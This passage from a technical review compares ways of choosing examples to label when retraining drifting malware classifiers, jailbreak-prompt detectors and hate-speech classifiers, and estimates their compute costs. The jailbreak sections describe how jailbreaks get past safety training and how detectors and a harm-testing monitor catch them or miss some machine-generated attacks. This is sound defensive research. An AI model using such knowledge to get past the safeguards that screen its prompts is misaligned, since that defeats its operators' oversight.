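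Li and colleagues also found that keeping only the most relevant features of an embedding improved detection by more than 10 points on average. But choosing those features required examples of the unfamiliar data, and the best features for one kind of unfamiliar image made detection of other kinds worse. A malware team would have to choose its features before it had examples of new malware families.

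Both scores miss new families that lie among benign apps, since the classifier will usually be confident about those too, so these families don't explain why distance does worse than MSP. Part of the reason is probably that CADE learns its distance separately from the classifier, as suggested for the SVM test. *Going Proactive and Explanatory Against Malware Concept Drift* (2024) makes the same criticism.

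A more basic reason is that finding wrong predictions and finding out-of-distribution examples require different rules. *Revisiting Confidence Estimation* (2024) derives the best rule for each. The best rule for catching wrong predictions rejects examples whose top class has a low true probability. The best rule for catching out-of-distribution examples rejects those with a small ratio p(x | in) / p(x | out), which is the density of x among familiar data divided by its density among unfamiliar data. Suppose one app lies in a crowded region where 55% of apps are benign, and another in a sparse region where 99% are. Predicting "benign" is wrong 45% of the time for the first and 1% for the second, but a distance score gives the second app the higher score. Misclassified familiar examples sit mostly where classes overlap, and the data there may be dense, so methods built for out-of-distribution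 detection often make errors harder to find.

That argument uses true probabilities. MSP is only the classifier's estimate of them, learned from older apps, and drift can make it badly wrong. The argument explains why distance is the wrong score for finding ordinary errors, but it doesn't guarantee that MSP is a good one.

### Why the order reverses when a team withholds predictions

Herzog and colleagues also tested having the detector withhold its least certain predictions and refer those apps to an analyst. At the start of each month, they set a score threshold that would have withheld an average of 400 predictions a month over the previous six months. They then computed F1 on the remaining predictions.

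| Hypercube, 400 labels a month | F1 before | F1 on the rest | Change, points | Share withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CADE, distance | 38.3% | 42.5% | +4.2 | 12.7% |
| CADE, MSP | 38.3% | 2.7% | −35.5 | 23.6% |
| Contrastive, pseudo loss | 39.1% | 43.2% | +4.1 | 16.2% |
| Contrastive, MSP | 39.1% | 25.8% | −13.3 | 10.2% |

The distance-based scores now look far better, although they captured fewer errors. This is because of how F1 is calculated. Withholding an error raises F1, withholding a correct detection of malware lowers it, and withholding a correct benign prediction leaves it unchanged, since F1 doesn't count correct benign predictions.

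A hypothetical month with the same F1 shows how strong this effect can be. A classifier sorts 3,400 apps, making 80 correct detections, raising 60 false alarms and missing 200 malicious apps. Score P withholds 400 apps, all predicted benign, of which 40 are missed malware. Score Q also withholds 400 but tends to select borderline detections. Its 400 include 50 false alarms, 10 missed malicious apps, 70 correct detections and 270 correctly classified benign apps.

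| | Correct detections left | False alarms left | Missed malware left | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing withheld | 80 | 60 | 200 | 38% |
| Score P | 80 | 60 | 160 | 42% |
| Score Q | 10 | 10 | 190 | 9% |

Score Q captures 60 errors and score P captures 40, but F1 falls by 29 points with Q and rises by 4 with P. Error capture counts a false alarm the same as a missed malicious app, and it leaves out lost detections.

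CADE's MSP seems to be an extreme case of score Q. In 31 of the 150 months (30 in each of five runs), it withheld so many predictions that fewer than 20 remained, and Herzog and colleagues excluded those months from the F1 figure. If the average share withheld, 23.6%, includes those months, they account for about 21 points of it, so the score withheld only around 4% of apps in the other months. F1 still fell to 2.7%, so nearly all the correct detections must have been in that 4%. The classifier was apparently almost certain about its benign predictions and unsure about nearly every app it flagged. Many of the scores were also tied, so no threshold could produce the intended 400 referrals, and the exact size of the drop deserves little weight.

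Pseudo loss also withheld more apps than MSP did. With a threshold fixed once in early 2022, it withheld 38% of the stream and gained 14.6 points instead of 4.1, but that gain would take more of the analysts' time.

Credibility, which compares an app's fit with that of labelled apps in its predicted class, gave the largest gains, of 6.0 to 7.0 points. This makes sense if most detections lie near the boundary, because MSP marks all of those as doubtful, whereas credibility is low only for detections that are unusually weak for a malicious app. These detectors had also selected their labels by credibility, so the comparison is less controlled than the pairs above.

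None of this measures how much malware the whole system catches, because the withheld apps go to analysts, who can correct the errors and confirm the detections. In the invented month, perfect review of all 400 apps would bring overall F1 to 52% with score P and 47% with score Q, a gap of 5 points instead of 33. The withholding test is useful to a team that acts automatically on whatever the detector doesn't refer to analysts, but it is less useful for choosing which apps to label for retraining.

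### Rankings that decay

F1 on Hypercube fell with every method, despite 400 new labels a month. Herzog and colleagues measured the trend as the median slope between all pairs of months, which was negative in every run. F1 fell by 0.81 points a month with CADE, the slowest decline, and by up to 1.61 with the other methods. Even CADE's decline adds up to more than 23 points over the 30 months.

A score's ability to rank errors can decline independently of F1. Herzog and colleagues measured this ability as the probability that a wrong prediction gets a higher uncertainty score than a correct one, which is 0.5 for an uninformative score. Between the first six months and the last six, this probability fell from 0.62 to 0.48 for pseudo loss and went from 0.64 to 0.65 for MSP on the same predictions. It fell from 0.56 to 0.51 for CADE's distance and rose from 0.54 to 0.59 for CADE's MSP. By late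 2024, both distance-based scores ranked errors about as well as chance over the full list.

MSP can have this problem too. With only 50 labels a month, its figure for the contrastive classifier fell from 0.67 to 0.58. On the AndroZoo data at the same budget, an ordinary neural network's F1 rose by 1.81 points a month while the figure for its MSP ranking fell from 0.76 to 0.46, so a team tracking only F1 would have missed the decline.

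### The older datasets give a different order

Herzog and colleagues repeated the comparison on APIGraph, AndroZoo and the five-year dataset that Barbero and colleagues collected for Transcendent. The table shows the share of errors captured with 400 labels a month. The last column is for DeepDrebin, an ordinary neural network on Drebin's features, with examples ranked by its own MSP.

| Errors captured (%) | Random | CADE, distance | CADE, MSP | Contrastive, pseudo loss | Contrastive, MSP | Ordinary network, MSP |
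|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypercube | 11.7 | 18.0 | 21.4 | 17.2 | 27.4 | 30.3 |
| APIGraph | 11.8 | 23.1 | 8.0 | 53.4 | 44.7 | 70.6 |
| AndroZoo | 37.0 | 40.0 | 41.4 | 71.8 | 72.0 | 64.0 |
| Transcendent data | 15.4 | 23.6 | 21.7 | 44.5 | 42.8 | 60.5 |

On APIGraph the order within both pairs reverses, and pseudo loss also leads at 200 labels, 41.9% to 38.7%. Chen and colleagues also found an advantage for pseudo loss on this dataset at the same budget. On the Transcendent data the distance-based scores are slightly ahead, and on AndroZoo the scores in each pair are nearly equal.

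CADE's reversal on APIGraph is due as much to a bad MSP as to a good distance. Its MSP captured fewer errors than random selection, so the classifier was more confident in its mistakes than in its correct predictions. On three of the four datasets, the ordinary network captured more of its own errors than either contrastive classifier did of its own, and by a wide margin on two. The ordinary network makes different errors, so this comparison is looser than the paired ones, but it suggests that a team using uncertainty to find errors may do better with a plainer classifier.

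The result of the withholding test reverses on APIGraph as well. Withholding predictions by CADE's distance lowered F1 on the rest by 16.9 points, while withholding by MSP raised it by 0.9. By the arithmetic above, withholding by distance must have removed many correct detections, as one would expect if new malware lies far from known groups but the classifier still recognises it.

Differences in training may explain part of the change. On the older datasets, the contrastive classifier learned from malware family labels, as Chen and colleagues designed it to. On Hypercube it learned only from benign and malicious labels, so nothing in its training rewarded keeping families together in the embedding, which pseudo loss depends on.

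The APIGraph data are also easier because an app counts as malware only if about 15 engines agree. As in the AndroZoo set, this high threshold removes the disputed apps. Chow and colleagues rebuilt the malware sample with other thresholds and reran the hierarchical contrastive classifier without monthly updates. Its area under time for F1 was 0.84 on the original data and 0.77 with a threshold of two engines, and over the last 18 months it fell from 0.84 to 0.68.

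The sources of the apps give classifiers a second shortcut. Almost all of APIGraph's benign apps come from Google Play, while 82% of its malware comes from VirusShare, a repository of malware samples. Chow and colleagues trained the contrastive classifier on benign and malicious apps from different markets. It reached an F1 of 0.94 on a test set built the same way, but 0.08 when they swapped the markets, because it had largely learned where an app came from. Error rankings on such data may not hold for a stream of apps in which harmless and malicious ones share a market, so Hypercube is probably the better guide to current use, though it is a single dataset.

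### Captured errors and useful labels

A selector that captures more errors doesn't necessarily produce a better classifier after retraining. One reviewer raised this objection to an earlier version of the study by Herzog and colleagues, who published the reviews. An app that the classifier gets right may still be very informative, and many of the apps it gets wrong may be redundant. In the month when 348 malicious AndroZoo apps shared the same features, a selector could capture most of the errors by filling its batch with those apps.

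The pairs also can't show how well each score would have selected labels, because only one score chose the labels in each pair. Both CADE rows come from a classifier retrained on apps that distance selected, and both rows of the contrastive classifier come from apps that MSP selected. Labels chosen by distance should correct the errors that lie far from known groups, which leaves the next month with proportionally more errors that distance can't find. If so, the test is somewhat unfair to distance in CADE's pair and to MSP in the other, where MSP still won by 10 points. In that case, MSP's win over pseudo loss is the more reliable of the two results, at least for a classifier trained without family labels.

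Herzog and colleagues accept that their reliability measures evaluate how well a score works for rejecting predictions, not how useful the chosen labels are, and they didn't run a version that labels apps at random. Their F1 figures hint that how well a score finds errors is only loosely connected to how much its chosen labels help retraining. CADE averaged an F1 of 38.3% after retraining on apps chosen by a score that captured 18.0% of its errors, while the ordinary network averaged 38.5% with a score that captured 30.3%.

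## Retraining detectors of jailbreak prompts

A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a language model ignore its safety training. Companies that run language models often screen each prompt with a detector, a classifier that blocks suspected jailbreaks. Detectors become outdated as people find new ways past the safety training, and analysts can read only a small part of the traffic, so the labelling problem resembles the one in malware detection. However, the main study of how these detectors become outdated uses human labels only in the first month.

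### A detector that labels its own training data

For *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. The harmless prompts come from WildChat, a collection of conversations with a public chatbot. About 900 jailbreaks come from forums and prompt-sharing sites, and the other 3,000 are simulated, so the paper's description of the data as real user interactions fits the harmless prompts better than the jailbreaks. For the simulation, they took 76 jailbreak texts from a website where users voted on them and drew ten a day, favouring those with many votes or fast-rising votes. They attached a different harmful request to nearly every simulated jailbreak. Each text appears about 40 times on average, so a detector that has learned a text once will probably recognise it again.

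Jailbreaks make up 17% of this dataset but far less of real traffic. Of about 19,700 WildChat prompts, Piet and colleagues read those that drew a toxic response and found 54 jailbreaks, or 0.3% of the total. At that rate, 100,000 prompts contain about 270 jailbreaks. A detector would raise about 1,000 false alarms on those 100,000 prompts at a false positive rate of 1%, and about 100 at 0.1%.

The detector is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.2, a 3-billion-parameter language model. When it was trained on the first month of data and never updated, its false negative rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. Piet and colleagues compared this with two kinds of weekly retraining. In one, people label every prompt that arrived that week. In the other, the previous week's detector labels the prompts, and the next version trains on those labels as if they were correct.

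| Retraining | Human labels | FNR at 1% FPR | FNR at 0.1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | First month | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Weekly, true labels | Every prompt | 0.2% | 0.3% |
| Weekly, own labels | First month | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The first month holds about 2,300 prompts if they arrived evenly, and labelling everything means about 540 labels a week. Nobody tested a budget between these extremes, such as 50 labels a week chosen by a selector. Self-labelling performed about as well as full labelling, so a selector could have added almost nothing on this data.

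To save computing, Piet and colleagues tried retraining the detector on only the most uncertain part of each week's prompts, still using its own labels rather than human ones. At a 1% FPR, the FNR rose from 0.2% with all the data to 2.2% with half of it and 3.2% with a tenth, and the detector did no better than one that was never retrained. The detector is most likely to mislabel the prompts it is uncertain about, so selecting them raises the share of wrong labels in the training data. An analyst would correct those labels, so the result isn't evidence against uncertainty sampling with human labels. The pseudo-labelling methods for malware instead keep the confident predictions.

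### Why slow change makes this possible

Piet and colleagues say self-labelling worked because jailbreaks drifted slowly. The fixed detector's confidence on new jailbreaks declined gradually, so a week-old detector still labelled nearly all of them correctly.

Suppose drift lowers a fixed detector's score for a typical new jailbreak by 0.03 a week, starting from 0.95, and the detector blocks anything that scores above 0.5. After about 15 weeks it misses the typical new jailbreak. If the detector is instead retrained every week on its own labels, new jailbreaks score about 0.92, so it labels them correctly, and after retraining its score for the next ones starts near 0.95 again. But if a new technique scores 0.1 when it first appears, the detector labels it harmless, and retraining on that label pushes the score even lower.

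Self-labelling fails when the first detector is weak. When the first detector was trained on one week of human labels instead of a month, self-labelling gave a false negative rate of 2.5% at a 1% false positive rate. This was slightly worse than no retraining (2.0%), while retraining on true labels each week gave 0.2%. A smaller model, TinyLlama, had a false negative rate of 5.4% with its own labels and 0.3% with true ones.

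Retraining a classifier on its own confident labels can also fail when the data changes abruptly. Shubeli, Vilenchik and Golan (2026), in *Self-Train, Then Buy*, trained hate-speech classifiers on one public dataset and moved them to another with different sources and definitions of hate. Over six such moves, retraining this way lowered the average probability that a hateful post scores higher than a harmless one from 0.672 to 0.647. In two of the six, the classifier wasn't confident enough about any post to label it.

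### A monitor that tests what a prompt does

For sudden changes, Piet and colleagues built a separate monitor that ignores how a prompt is worded. It checks whether the language model's response was harmful. If so, another model separates the suspected jailbreak text from the request, and the monitor combines that text with ten other harmful requests, each from a different category of harm. It flags the prompt if the responses show at least five kinds of harm. This should distinguish general-purpose jailbreaks, which work with many requests, from prompts that drew one harmful answer by accident.

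At a 1% false positive rate, the monitor caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that drew a harmful response and 81.5% of all attempts, well below the retrained detector. The monitor did better than the detector on two kinds of machine-generated attack absent from the dataset. Among those that drew a harmful response, it caught 79% of one kind and 51% of the other, while the detector caught 14% and 10%.

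On the original dataset, 57% of the jailbreaks that the retrained detector missed drew a harmful response, and the monitor caught 75% of those. But at an FNR of 0.2%, the detector missed only about seven jailbreaks, so probably four drew a harmful response and the monitor caught three. The machine-generated attacks are much better evidence that the monitor helps.

Piet and colleagues suggest sending the jailbreaks that the monitor finds to analysts, who could add them to the detector's training data. The monitor would then select examples without relying on uncertainty or distance, and it could pick out errors that the detector makes with complete confidence. It can't select failed jailbreak attempts, and it finds successful ones only after the language model has answered.

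### AdaptiveGuard and unfamiliar prompts

Yang, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *AdaptiveGuard*, use distance to decide when a detector needs updating. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a small language model, on 6,905 safe and 12,233 unsafe prompts in ordinary language, each under 100 characters. Another 17,176 jailbreak prompts served as examples of unfamiliar input. These didn't train the safe-or-unsafe decision, only an additional loss based on an energy score,

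s(x) = −T · log Σ exp(zᵢ / T),

where the zᵢ are the classifier's raw outputs and T is a constant. The score is low when at least one output is large. Training penalises ordinary prompts whose score is above one limit and jailbreaks whose score is below another.

In use, AdaptiveGuard measures how far a prompt's embedding f lies from the average embedding μ of each class, safe and unsafe:

d = √[(f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)].

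AdaptiveGuard measures a prompt's Mahalanobis distance to the average of each of two classes. This distance uses the covariance matrix Σ to measure each direction in units of the data's usual spread. If ordinary prompts vary by 3 in one direction and by 0.5 in another, a prompt 3 away from the average is at distance 1 along the first direction and 6 along the second. AdaptiveGuard takes the smaller of the two class distances and flags the prompt as out-of-distribution if that distance is above the 99th percentile for training prompts.

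The test used 1,050 jailbreaks of ten types and 954 ordinary prompts. The paper's abstract reports a detection accuracy of 96%, but this figure is an F1 of 96.1%, from a precision of 96.8% and a recall of 95.5%. These figures imply that the detector flagged about 3.5% of ordinary prompts. If 1% of 10,000 prompts were unfamiliar jailbreaks, it would find about 95 of them and wrongly flag about 340 ordinary prompts. The test may be easy, because the training loss already included thousands of jailbreaks and because length alone may separate many of the test jailbreaks from short everyday prompts.

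Each flagged prompt then triggers a LoRA update, which trains a small number of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. AdaptiveGuard reached its best rate of blocking held-out jailbreaks after a median of 2 updates (range 2 to 38 across attack types). LlamaGuard, a larger detector updated in the same way, needed a median of 4. These updates used only jailbreaks that the OOD score had correctly flagged, so no false alarms entered the training data. In real use, somebody would have to remove false alarms, because the score flags unusual prompts, including safe ones.

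The median F1 on the 954 ordinary prompts was 85% after the updates and changed by no more than 0.4 points during them, so the detector lost very little on old data. But two thirds of those prompts are unsafe, so a detector that blocked everything would score about 80% if F1 counts unsafe prompts as positives. Updating all the weights instead of using LoRA gave an F1 of 80.0% to 80.1% for every attack type and blocked every jailbreak, which suggests the detector had learned to block nearly everything. The updates contained no safe prompts to prevent this.

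AdaptiveGuard's score isn't contrastive, because its loss is computed on each prompt separately rather than on pairs. In the study, distance in an embedding separated unfamiliar attacks from ordinary prompts better than the energy score or disagreement among several versions of the model did. The study doesn't show whether contrastive training would improve this separation. It also doesn't show whether the flagged prompts are the best ones to label, because it didn't compare updates on them with updates on random or uncertain prompts.

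*Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) uses a representation closer to that of contrastive out-of-distribution selection. After contrastive training, a detector based on distance to stored prototypes reached 95.2% accuracy on one benchmark, compared with 95.5% for a classifier on the same embedding. The test did not involve selecting examples to label.

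### When the new harm looks ordinary

Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, retested AdaptiveGuard on six threats that got past a commercial detector from the security company Sangfor between April and June 2026. Three disguised familiar harms in a new form, and the other three were new categories of harm in ordinary language, such as false claims about territory. On two of these new categories, AdaptiveGuard's out-of-distribution score never triggered an update, and its F1 stayed at 19% and 70%. After retraining, Sangfor's detector reached an F1 of 99% on both.

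Sangfor's system also uses distance, but measures it in a general text embedding instead of the detector's own. A conversation's score is its average cosine distance to the ten nearest training examples. The system clusters the conversations that score above a threshold, and staff review any cluster with at least 30 members. This minimum keeps staff from labeling isolated oddities, but it also delays review of a rare attack until 30 similar examples have arrived. Ming and colleagues do not report comparing this score with random selection or uncertainty sampling, and they note that new categories surface mainly through customers' complaints.

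For each threat, language models write about 4,000 labelled examples, and the system keeps every one that the current detector classifies wrongly or with low confidence, plus a share of the easy ones. Keeping only the hard examples gave F1 scores of 90.1% and 89.4% on two threats, and adding the easy ones raised them to 98.6% and 98.4%. Training only on difficult examples can therefore hurt performance even when the labels are correct.

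A few examples of a new attack type can be enough to improve a detector substantially. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, a 2026 study of a detector for instructions hidden in a model's input, traced every missed attack in its repeated runs to types absent from the training data. Adding 24 examples of those types raised accuracy from about 75% to 96.5%, and adding more made no clear difference. A selector that finds the first few examples of a new type would therefore be very useful.

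### Selectors compared on a fixed budget

The closest 2026 tests of selectors with a fixed number of human labels concern hate speech rather than jailbreaks. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (Silcock and Löwe, 2026) trained classifiers to find hate speech against religious groups, which made up 1.3% of a pool of 31,587 comments. Each run began with 100 labeled comments, in which all the hate speech targeted Muslims. The selector then chose 1,000 more comments to label. The results are averages over 25 runs.

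| Selector | F1 | Recall, religions missing at the start | Recall, Muslims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| Least confidence | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.10 |
| BADGE | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| CoreSet | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Discriminative active learning | 0.16 | 0.55 | 0.53 |

Discriminative active learning looks for unfamiliar examples without contrastive training. It trains a second classifier to tell labelled from unlabelled comments, then picks the comments that look least like the labelled ones. It found 101 hateful comments to label, 94 of them from the missing groups. Least confidence found 69, with 39% from those groups, because the classifier was already confident that the other hateful comments were harmless. This is the same failure as in Dasgupta's four-group example, but in a trained language model. However, CoreSet, which also looks for unfamiliar examples, did no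 better than random selection, and precision was below 0.2 for every selector.

On news articles, where the classifier separated the rare class well, least confidence had the highest F1 (0.73) and recovered 90% of the missing group. Discriminative active learning recovered 91%, but its F1 was only 0.63 because it used more labels on irrelevant articles.

Two other tests found little difference between selectors. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues, 2026) compared entropy, BALD, CoreSet and BADGE on German TikTok comments with up to 530 labels, and none reliably beat random selection. The researchers had already filtered the pool for comments about immigration and enriched it with hostile ones, which leaves less room for a selector to help. Shubeli and colleagues tested five selection rules together with training labels from a strong language model. With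 200 human labels, adding the model's labels improved the ranking measure by 0.100, while the choice of rule changed it by less than 0.01.

### Live traffic and replays

In Sangfor's record, the team learns of gaps in its detector partly from customers, who report some threats. Staff then have to decide whether a cluster of prompts is a new harm, a change in harmless use or noise. Some categories are new because regulators have just restricted the content, so a prompt that was acceptable last month may need a different label now. Experiments that replay malware data leave out the step of discovering gaps because the researchers already have every label.

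Replaying past data lets researchers test different selectors, or random picks, on the same month and count what each one missed. Malware researchers can do this with records covering up to twelve years, whereas *JailbreaksOverTime* covers ten months and most of its attacks are simulated. Live deployment doesn't allow this comparison because the traffic passes only once. Sangfor's system handled 14 of the 15 new threats it took on between April and June 2026, but that count includes only threats that somebody noticed.

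## What each method costs to run

Researchers usually compare selectors at an equal number of labels and leave out the compute each one uses. Nearly every selector needs little compute to score a pool. Training an extra network to measure distances takes far more, and published timings often omit it.

### Counting the steps

Suppose the pool holds N apps and the training set holds L. The labelling budget is B apps, there are K classes, and each embedding has d numbers. The classifier predicts a label for every app in the pool before selection starts. Uncertainty sampling reuses those predictions, so it adds only about one subtraction per app and a sort. A network's top probability is often so close to 1 that it rounds to exactly 1, which leaves all such apps tied. Herzog and colleagues avoid these ties by computing uncertainty from the gap between the network's two raw outputs, which adds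 no computation.

CADE can't reuse an ordinary classifier's predictions, so a team has to train its autoencoder, encode the L labelled apps to find each class's centroid and spread, encode the N new apps, and compute N × K distances over d numbers each. K, the number of classes, can exceed 100 because each malware family is its own class here.

Pseudo loss needs less extra encoding because a contrastive classifier already embeds every new app to make its prediction. Only the labelled apps need encoding again after each retraining. Finding the nearest neighbours of N new apps among L labelled apps by brute force then takes N × L distance calculations.

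BALD repeats the prediction step T times with dropout on. The usual greedy version of CoreSet computes N × L distances, then another N each time it adds an app to the batch. BADGE ignores the labelled apps, but it builds a vector of K × d numbers for each new app and computes N distances after every pick. Credibility needs labelled apps that the classifier didn't train on. Herzog and colleagues train five classifiers for its cross-conformal form, while the other selectors need one.

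The table applies these counts to a month of APIGraph, with N = 4,000, L = 30,679, B = 200 and d = 128. The figures are for the four-layer encoder that Chen and colleagues used, which has about 0.92 million weights with APIGraph's 1,159 features as input. CADE has 105 classes, one for benign apps and one for each of the 104 families.

| Selector | Work added to the predictions | Multiplications |
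|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | One subtraction per app | Almost none |
| BADGE | B × N distances | 0.2 billion |
| CADE, encoder already trained | Encode L + N apps, N × K distances | 32 billion |
| Pseudo loss | Encode L apps, N × L distances | 44 billion |
| CoreSet | Encode L apps, N × L + B × N distances | 44 billion |
| BALD, T = 50 | 50 more predictions per app | 184 billion |

A graphics processor (GPU) that does a trillion multiplications a second would finish the slowest of these in a fifth of a second. Training CADE's autoencoder from scratch for 150 epochs, or passes through the training set, takes about 25 trillion multiplications, roughly 800 times as many as CADE's scoring. This assumes that a training step takes three times as many multiplications as a prediction.

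Scoring a larger pool takes more computation. For a million apps a month, pseudo loss would need about 4 trillion multiplications and BALD 46 trillion, which is more than training the autoencoder takes. At the same speed, even BALD's arithmetic would take under a minute, although loading the data would add to that.

### Measured query times

Krishnan and colleagues timed the scoring step of image selectors on a single machine, with each selector choosing 1,000 photographs from 10,000 using a ResNet-18 network. SCAL, their contrastive selector, was 11 times faster than CoreSet and 26 times faster than BALD with 50 passes. Entropy took 73% as long as SCAL.

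All these times include a first pass of the network over the pool, which a classifier already in use would make anyway. Without that pass, entropy would take almost no time and SCAL about a quarter of its measured time. The timings also leave out training. SCAL's scores work best on a network trained with a contrastive loss, so a fair comparison would include any extra time that this training takes.

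In *An Analysis of Active Learning Algorithms using Real-World Crowd-sourced Text Annotations*, Totakura, Singh and colleagues (2026) timed selectors on a pool of 2,500 texts. They used the language model BERT on a workstation with two Quadro RTX 5000 GPUs. None of their selectors was contrastive, but the timings show how long it takes to build a varied batch. The table gives the average seconds per round.

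| Selector | News articles | Consumer complaints | Film plots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.2 | 5.6 | 2.3 |
| Entropy | 12.8 | 17.6 | 18.7 |
| BADGE | 25.5 | 28.1 | 23.5 |
| CoreSet | 35.6 | 35.7 | 37.1 |
| CEAL | 1,466 | 1,305 | 809 |

The first four selectors each chose about 20 texts to label per round. On the news articles, CoreSet took 23 seconds longer per round than entropy, or a little over a second per label, which is less time than a person needs to read and classify an article. CEAL scores every possible pair of text and annotator to choose both, which took about 90 seconds per label. That could be longer than it takes to read a short news article.

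Malware labels are much slower to produce. At 80 reviews in an eight-hour day, each takes six minutes, so even CEAL's 90 seconds of computing per label could be justified if the labels were good enough.

### Training times

The largest published speed-up in the malware studies is in training. Haque and colleagues report that CITADEL trains 24 times faster than Chen and colleagues' hierarchical contrastive method and needs 13 times fewer operations. They measured both on random samples of APIGraph apps, using a server with four Nvidia H100 GPUs. With 100,000 apps, one epoch of initial training plus one of retraining took CITADEL 96 seconds and the hierarchical method 2,312 seconds.

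The ratio was above 100 for samples of 1,000 apps or fewer and settled at 21 to 24 for samples of 50,000 or more. Haque and colleagues used batches of 10 apps, whereas Chen and colleagues' method normally uses 1,024. Small batches leave a GPU idle much of the time, so the ratio could be quite different at normal batch sizes.

CITADEL's total of 4.2 million operations for 100,000 apps comes to 42 per app, far too few to be the multiplications of a neural network. The operations counted are probably calls to library routines, so the total is a poor measure of the arithmetic performed.

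The speed-up, whatever its exact size, compares two training procedures over one epoch of each stage. It doesn't show that uncertainty sampling is faster than selecting by distance, because CITADEL itself selects partly by distance and trains with a contrastive loss. Total training time also depends on the number of epochs. In Herzog and colleagues' settings, the hierarchical method on APIGraph trained for 250 epochs at the start and 100 a month afterwards.

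Haque and colleagues give no running time for CADE. They say only that its overhead is comparable to that of the hierarchical method, because of CADE's clustering and projections into the embedding.

### An estimate for CADE

Herzog and colleagues publish the training settings for their Hypercube test, so we can count each network's passes, where one pass processes one app once. CADE's autoencoder trains from scratch every month, for 150 epochs on the whole labelled set. That set starts at 67,953 apps, which takes about 10.2 million passes, and grows to about 82,000 apps by the last month, which takes about 12.3 million. A small classifier then trains for 50 epochs.

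The ordinary network, which selects by uncertainty, continues training from its old weights for 10 epochs. It trains on 66% of the latest 5,000 labelled apps, which takes about 33,000 passes. CADE's autoencoder makes about 300 times as many passes, and each takes about five times as much computation because the autoencoder has 10.9 million weights and the ordinary network has 2.0 million.

Most of this gap comes from the update policy rather than from CADE's way of scoring. The factor of 300 is the product of three differences:

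- training on the whole labelled set instead of the latest 5,000 apps (a factor of 14);
- using all of those apps instead of 66% of them (1.5);
- training for 150 epochs instead of 10 (15).

On APIGraph, Herzog and colleagues retrained both networks from scratch each month on all the labelled apps. The ordinary network trained for 30 or 50 epochs and CADE's autoencoder for 150, which narrows the gap to three to five times as many passes over the data.

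CADE encodes only about 72,000 apps to score a month of Hypercube with a trained encoder, which takes less than 1% as many passes as its monthly training. A team could therefore train the encoder once and reuse it for several months, adding a centroid for each new family. However, the old encoder would not have been trained to separate the new families, so its distances could become less reliable as the apps drift.

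A contrastive classifier can also be trained with less compute. The adapted version of Chen and colleagues' classifier trains for 40 epochs on at most 5,000 recent apps, which is about 200,000 passes, or twice that counting the same-class partner the method draws for each app. Ranking by pseudo loss then adds only the encoding and the neighbour search.

### The break-even rule

Let B_u and B_c be the monthly labels that uncertainty sampling and a contrastive selector need to reach the same F1. Let c be the cost of a label, and M_u and M_c the monthly cost of computing. The contrastive selector pays for itself if

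(B_u − B_c) × c > M_c − M_u.

The left side is the value of the labels saved and the right side is the price of the extra computing.

APIGraph is a favourable case for CADE. In Chen and colleagues' replay, the rebuilt CADE scored at least as well with 200 labels a month as warm-started uncertainty sampling did with 400. This saved 200 labels a month, or 2.5 analyst-days at 80 reviews a day.

We can estimate the extra computing from Haque and colleagues' timing of the hierarchical method, which they consider comparable to CADE. They report 2,312 seconds for 100,000 apps, which is 12 milliseconds per pass if both epochs covered all the apps and 23 if only one did. Refitting CADE for 150 epochs on APIGraph takes 4.6 million passes at the start of the record and 6.7 million at the end, or 15 to 43 hours a month. This is probably a large overestimate, because larger batches would use the GPU more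 efficiently.

If an analyst's hour costs $50 and a GPU-hour costs $3, the 2.5 analyst-days are worth $1,000. The refit costs $45 to $130, or up to $520 if the timed runs kept all four GPUs busy, so CADE pays for itself on these assumptions.

Frequent refitting or maintenance could reverse the result. A team that refits CADE every day instead of every month would pay about 30 times as much for computing, or at least $1,300, without saving any more labels. If an engineer whose time costs as much as an analyst's spends more than two days a month maintaining the second network, almost none of the saving is left.

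### How many labels CADE saves

The saving depends mostly on B_u − B_c, which varies in both sign and size. The table compares CADE with uncertainty sampling in three studies and gives the saving in analyst-days, assuming 80 reviews a day. Budgets marked "about" are linearly interpolated between tested budgets.

| Study and data | CADE | Uncertainty sampling | Labels CADE saves a month | Analyst-days |
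|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, APIGraph | 200 labels, F1 90.0 | 400 labels, F1 89.2 | At least 200 | 2.5 |
| Haque and colleagues, APIGraph | 200 labels, F1 88.9 | 400 labels, F1 88.9 | 200 | 2.5 |
| Herzog and colleagues, APIGraph | 400 labels, F1 89.4 | 50 labels, F1 89.7 | −350 or worse | −4.4 |
| Chen and colleagues, AndroZoo | 400 labels, F1 68.0 | About 170 labels, F1 68.0 | −230 | −2.9 |
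| Haque and colleagues, AndroZoo | 400 labels, F1 60.1 | About 110 labels, F1 60.1 | −290 | −3.6 |
| Herzog and colleagues, AndroZoo | About 300 labels, F1 71.5 | 400 labels, F1 71.5 | 100 | 1.3 |

On AndroZoo at 400 labels, the saving in labels disappears in two of the three studies, so a team would need more labels as well as more computing. The third study, which averages four of CADE's five runs, still shows a saving, as does Chen and colleagues' cold-started CADE. Results on AndroZoo vary too much between runs to establish whether there is a saving.

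The APIGraph saving is also fragile, because uncertainty sampling's learning curve is nearly flat there. In Chen and colleagues' replay, going from 200 to 400 labels raised its F1 by only 0.7 points, so an error of half a point in either method's F1 moves the break-even budget by about 150 labels. At 100 labels a month, the warm-started CADE's F1 was 0.7 points below uncertainty sampling's, and it saved nothing.

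If the curves are flat, the team may not need the extra labels at all. If 200 more labels raise F1 by 0.7 points, a team might sensibly stop at 200 with either selector. CADE then saves no labels, because the team wouldn't have bought more anyway, but it gives a slightly better classifier for $45 to $130. Totakura and colleagues found an even flatter curve on news articles, where accuracy hardly changed after the first 500 labels.

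For a team that already runs a contrastive classifier, pseudo loss adds only seconds of computing. On APIGraph it seemed to save a quarter of the labels, or about 55 of 200, which comes to 0.7 analyst-days a month. Han and colleagues found a smaller lead when they repeated the comparison, which would reduce the saving, but even a small saving would justify so little computing.

### What a label costs

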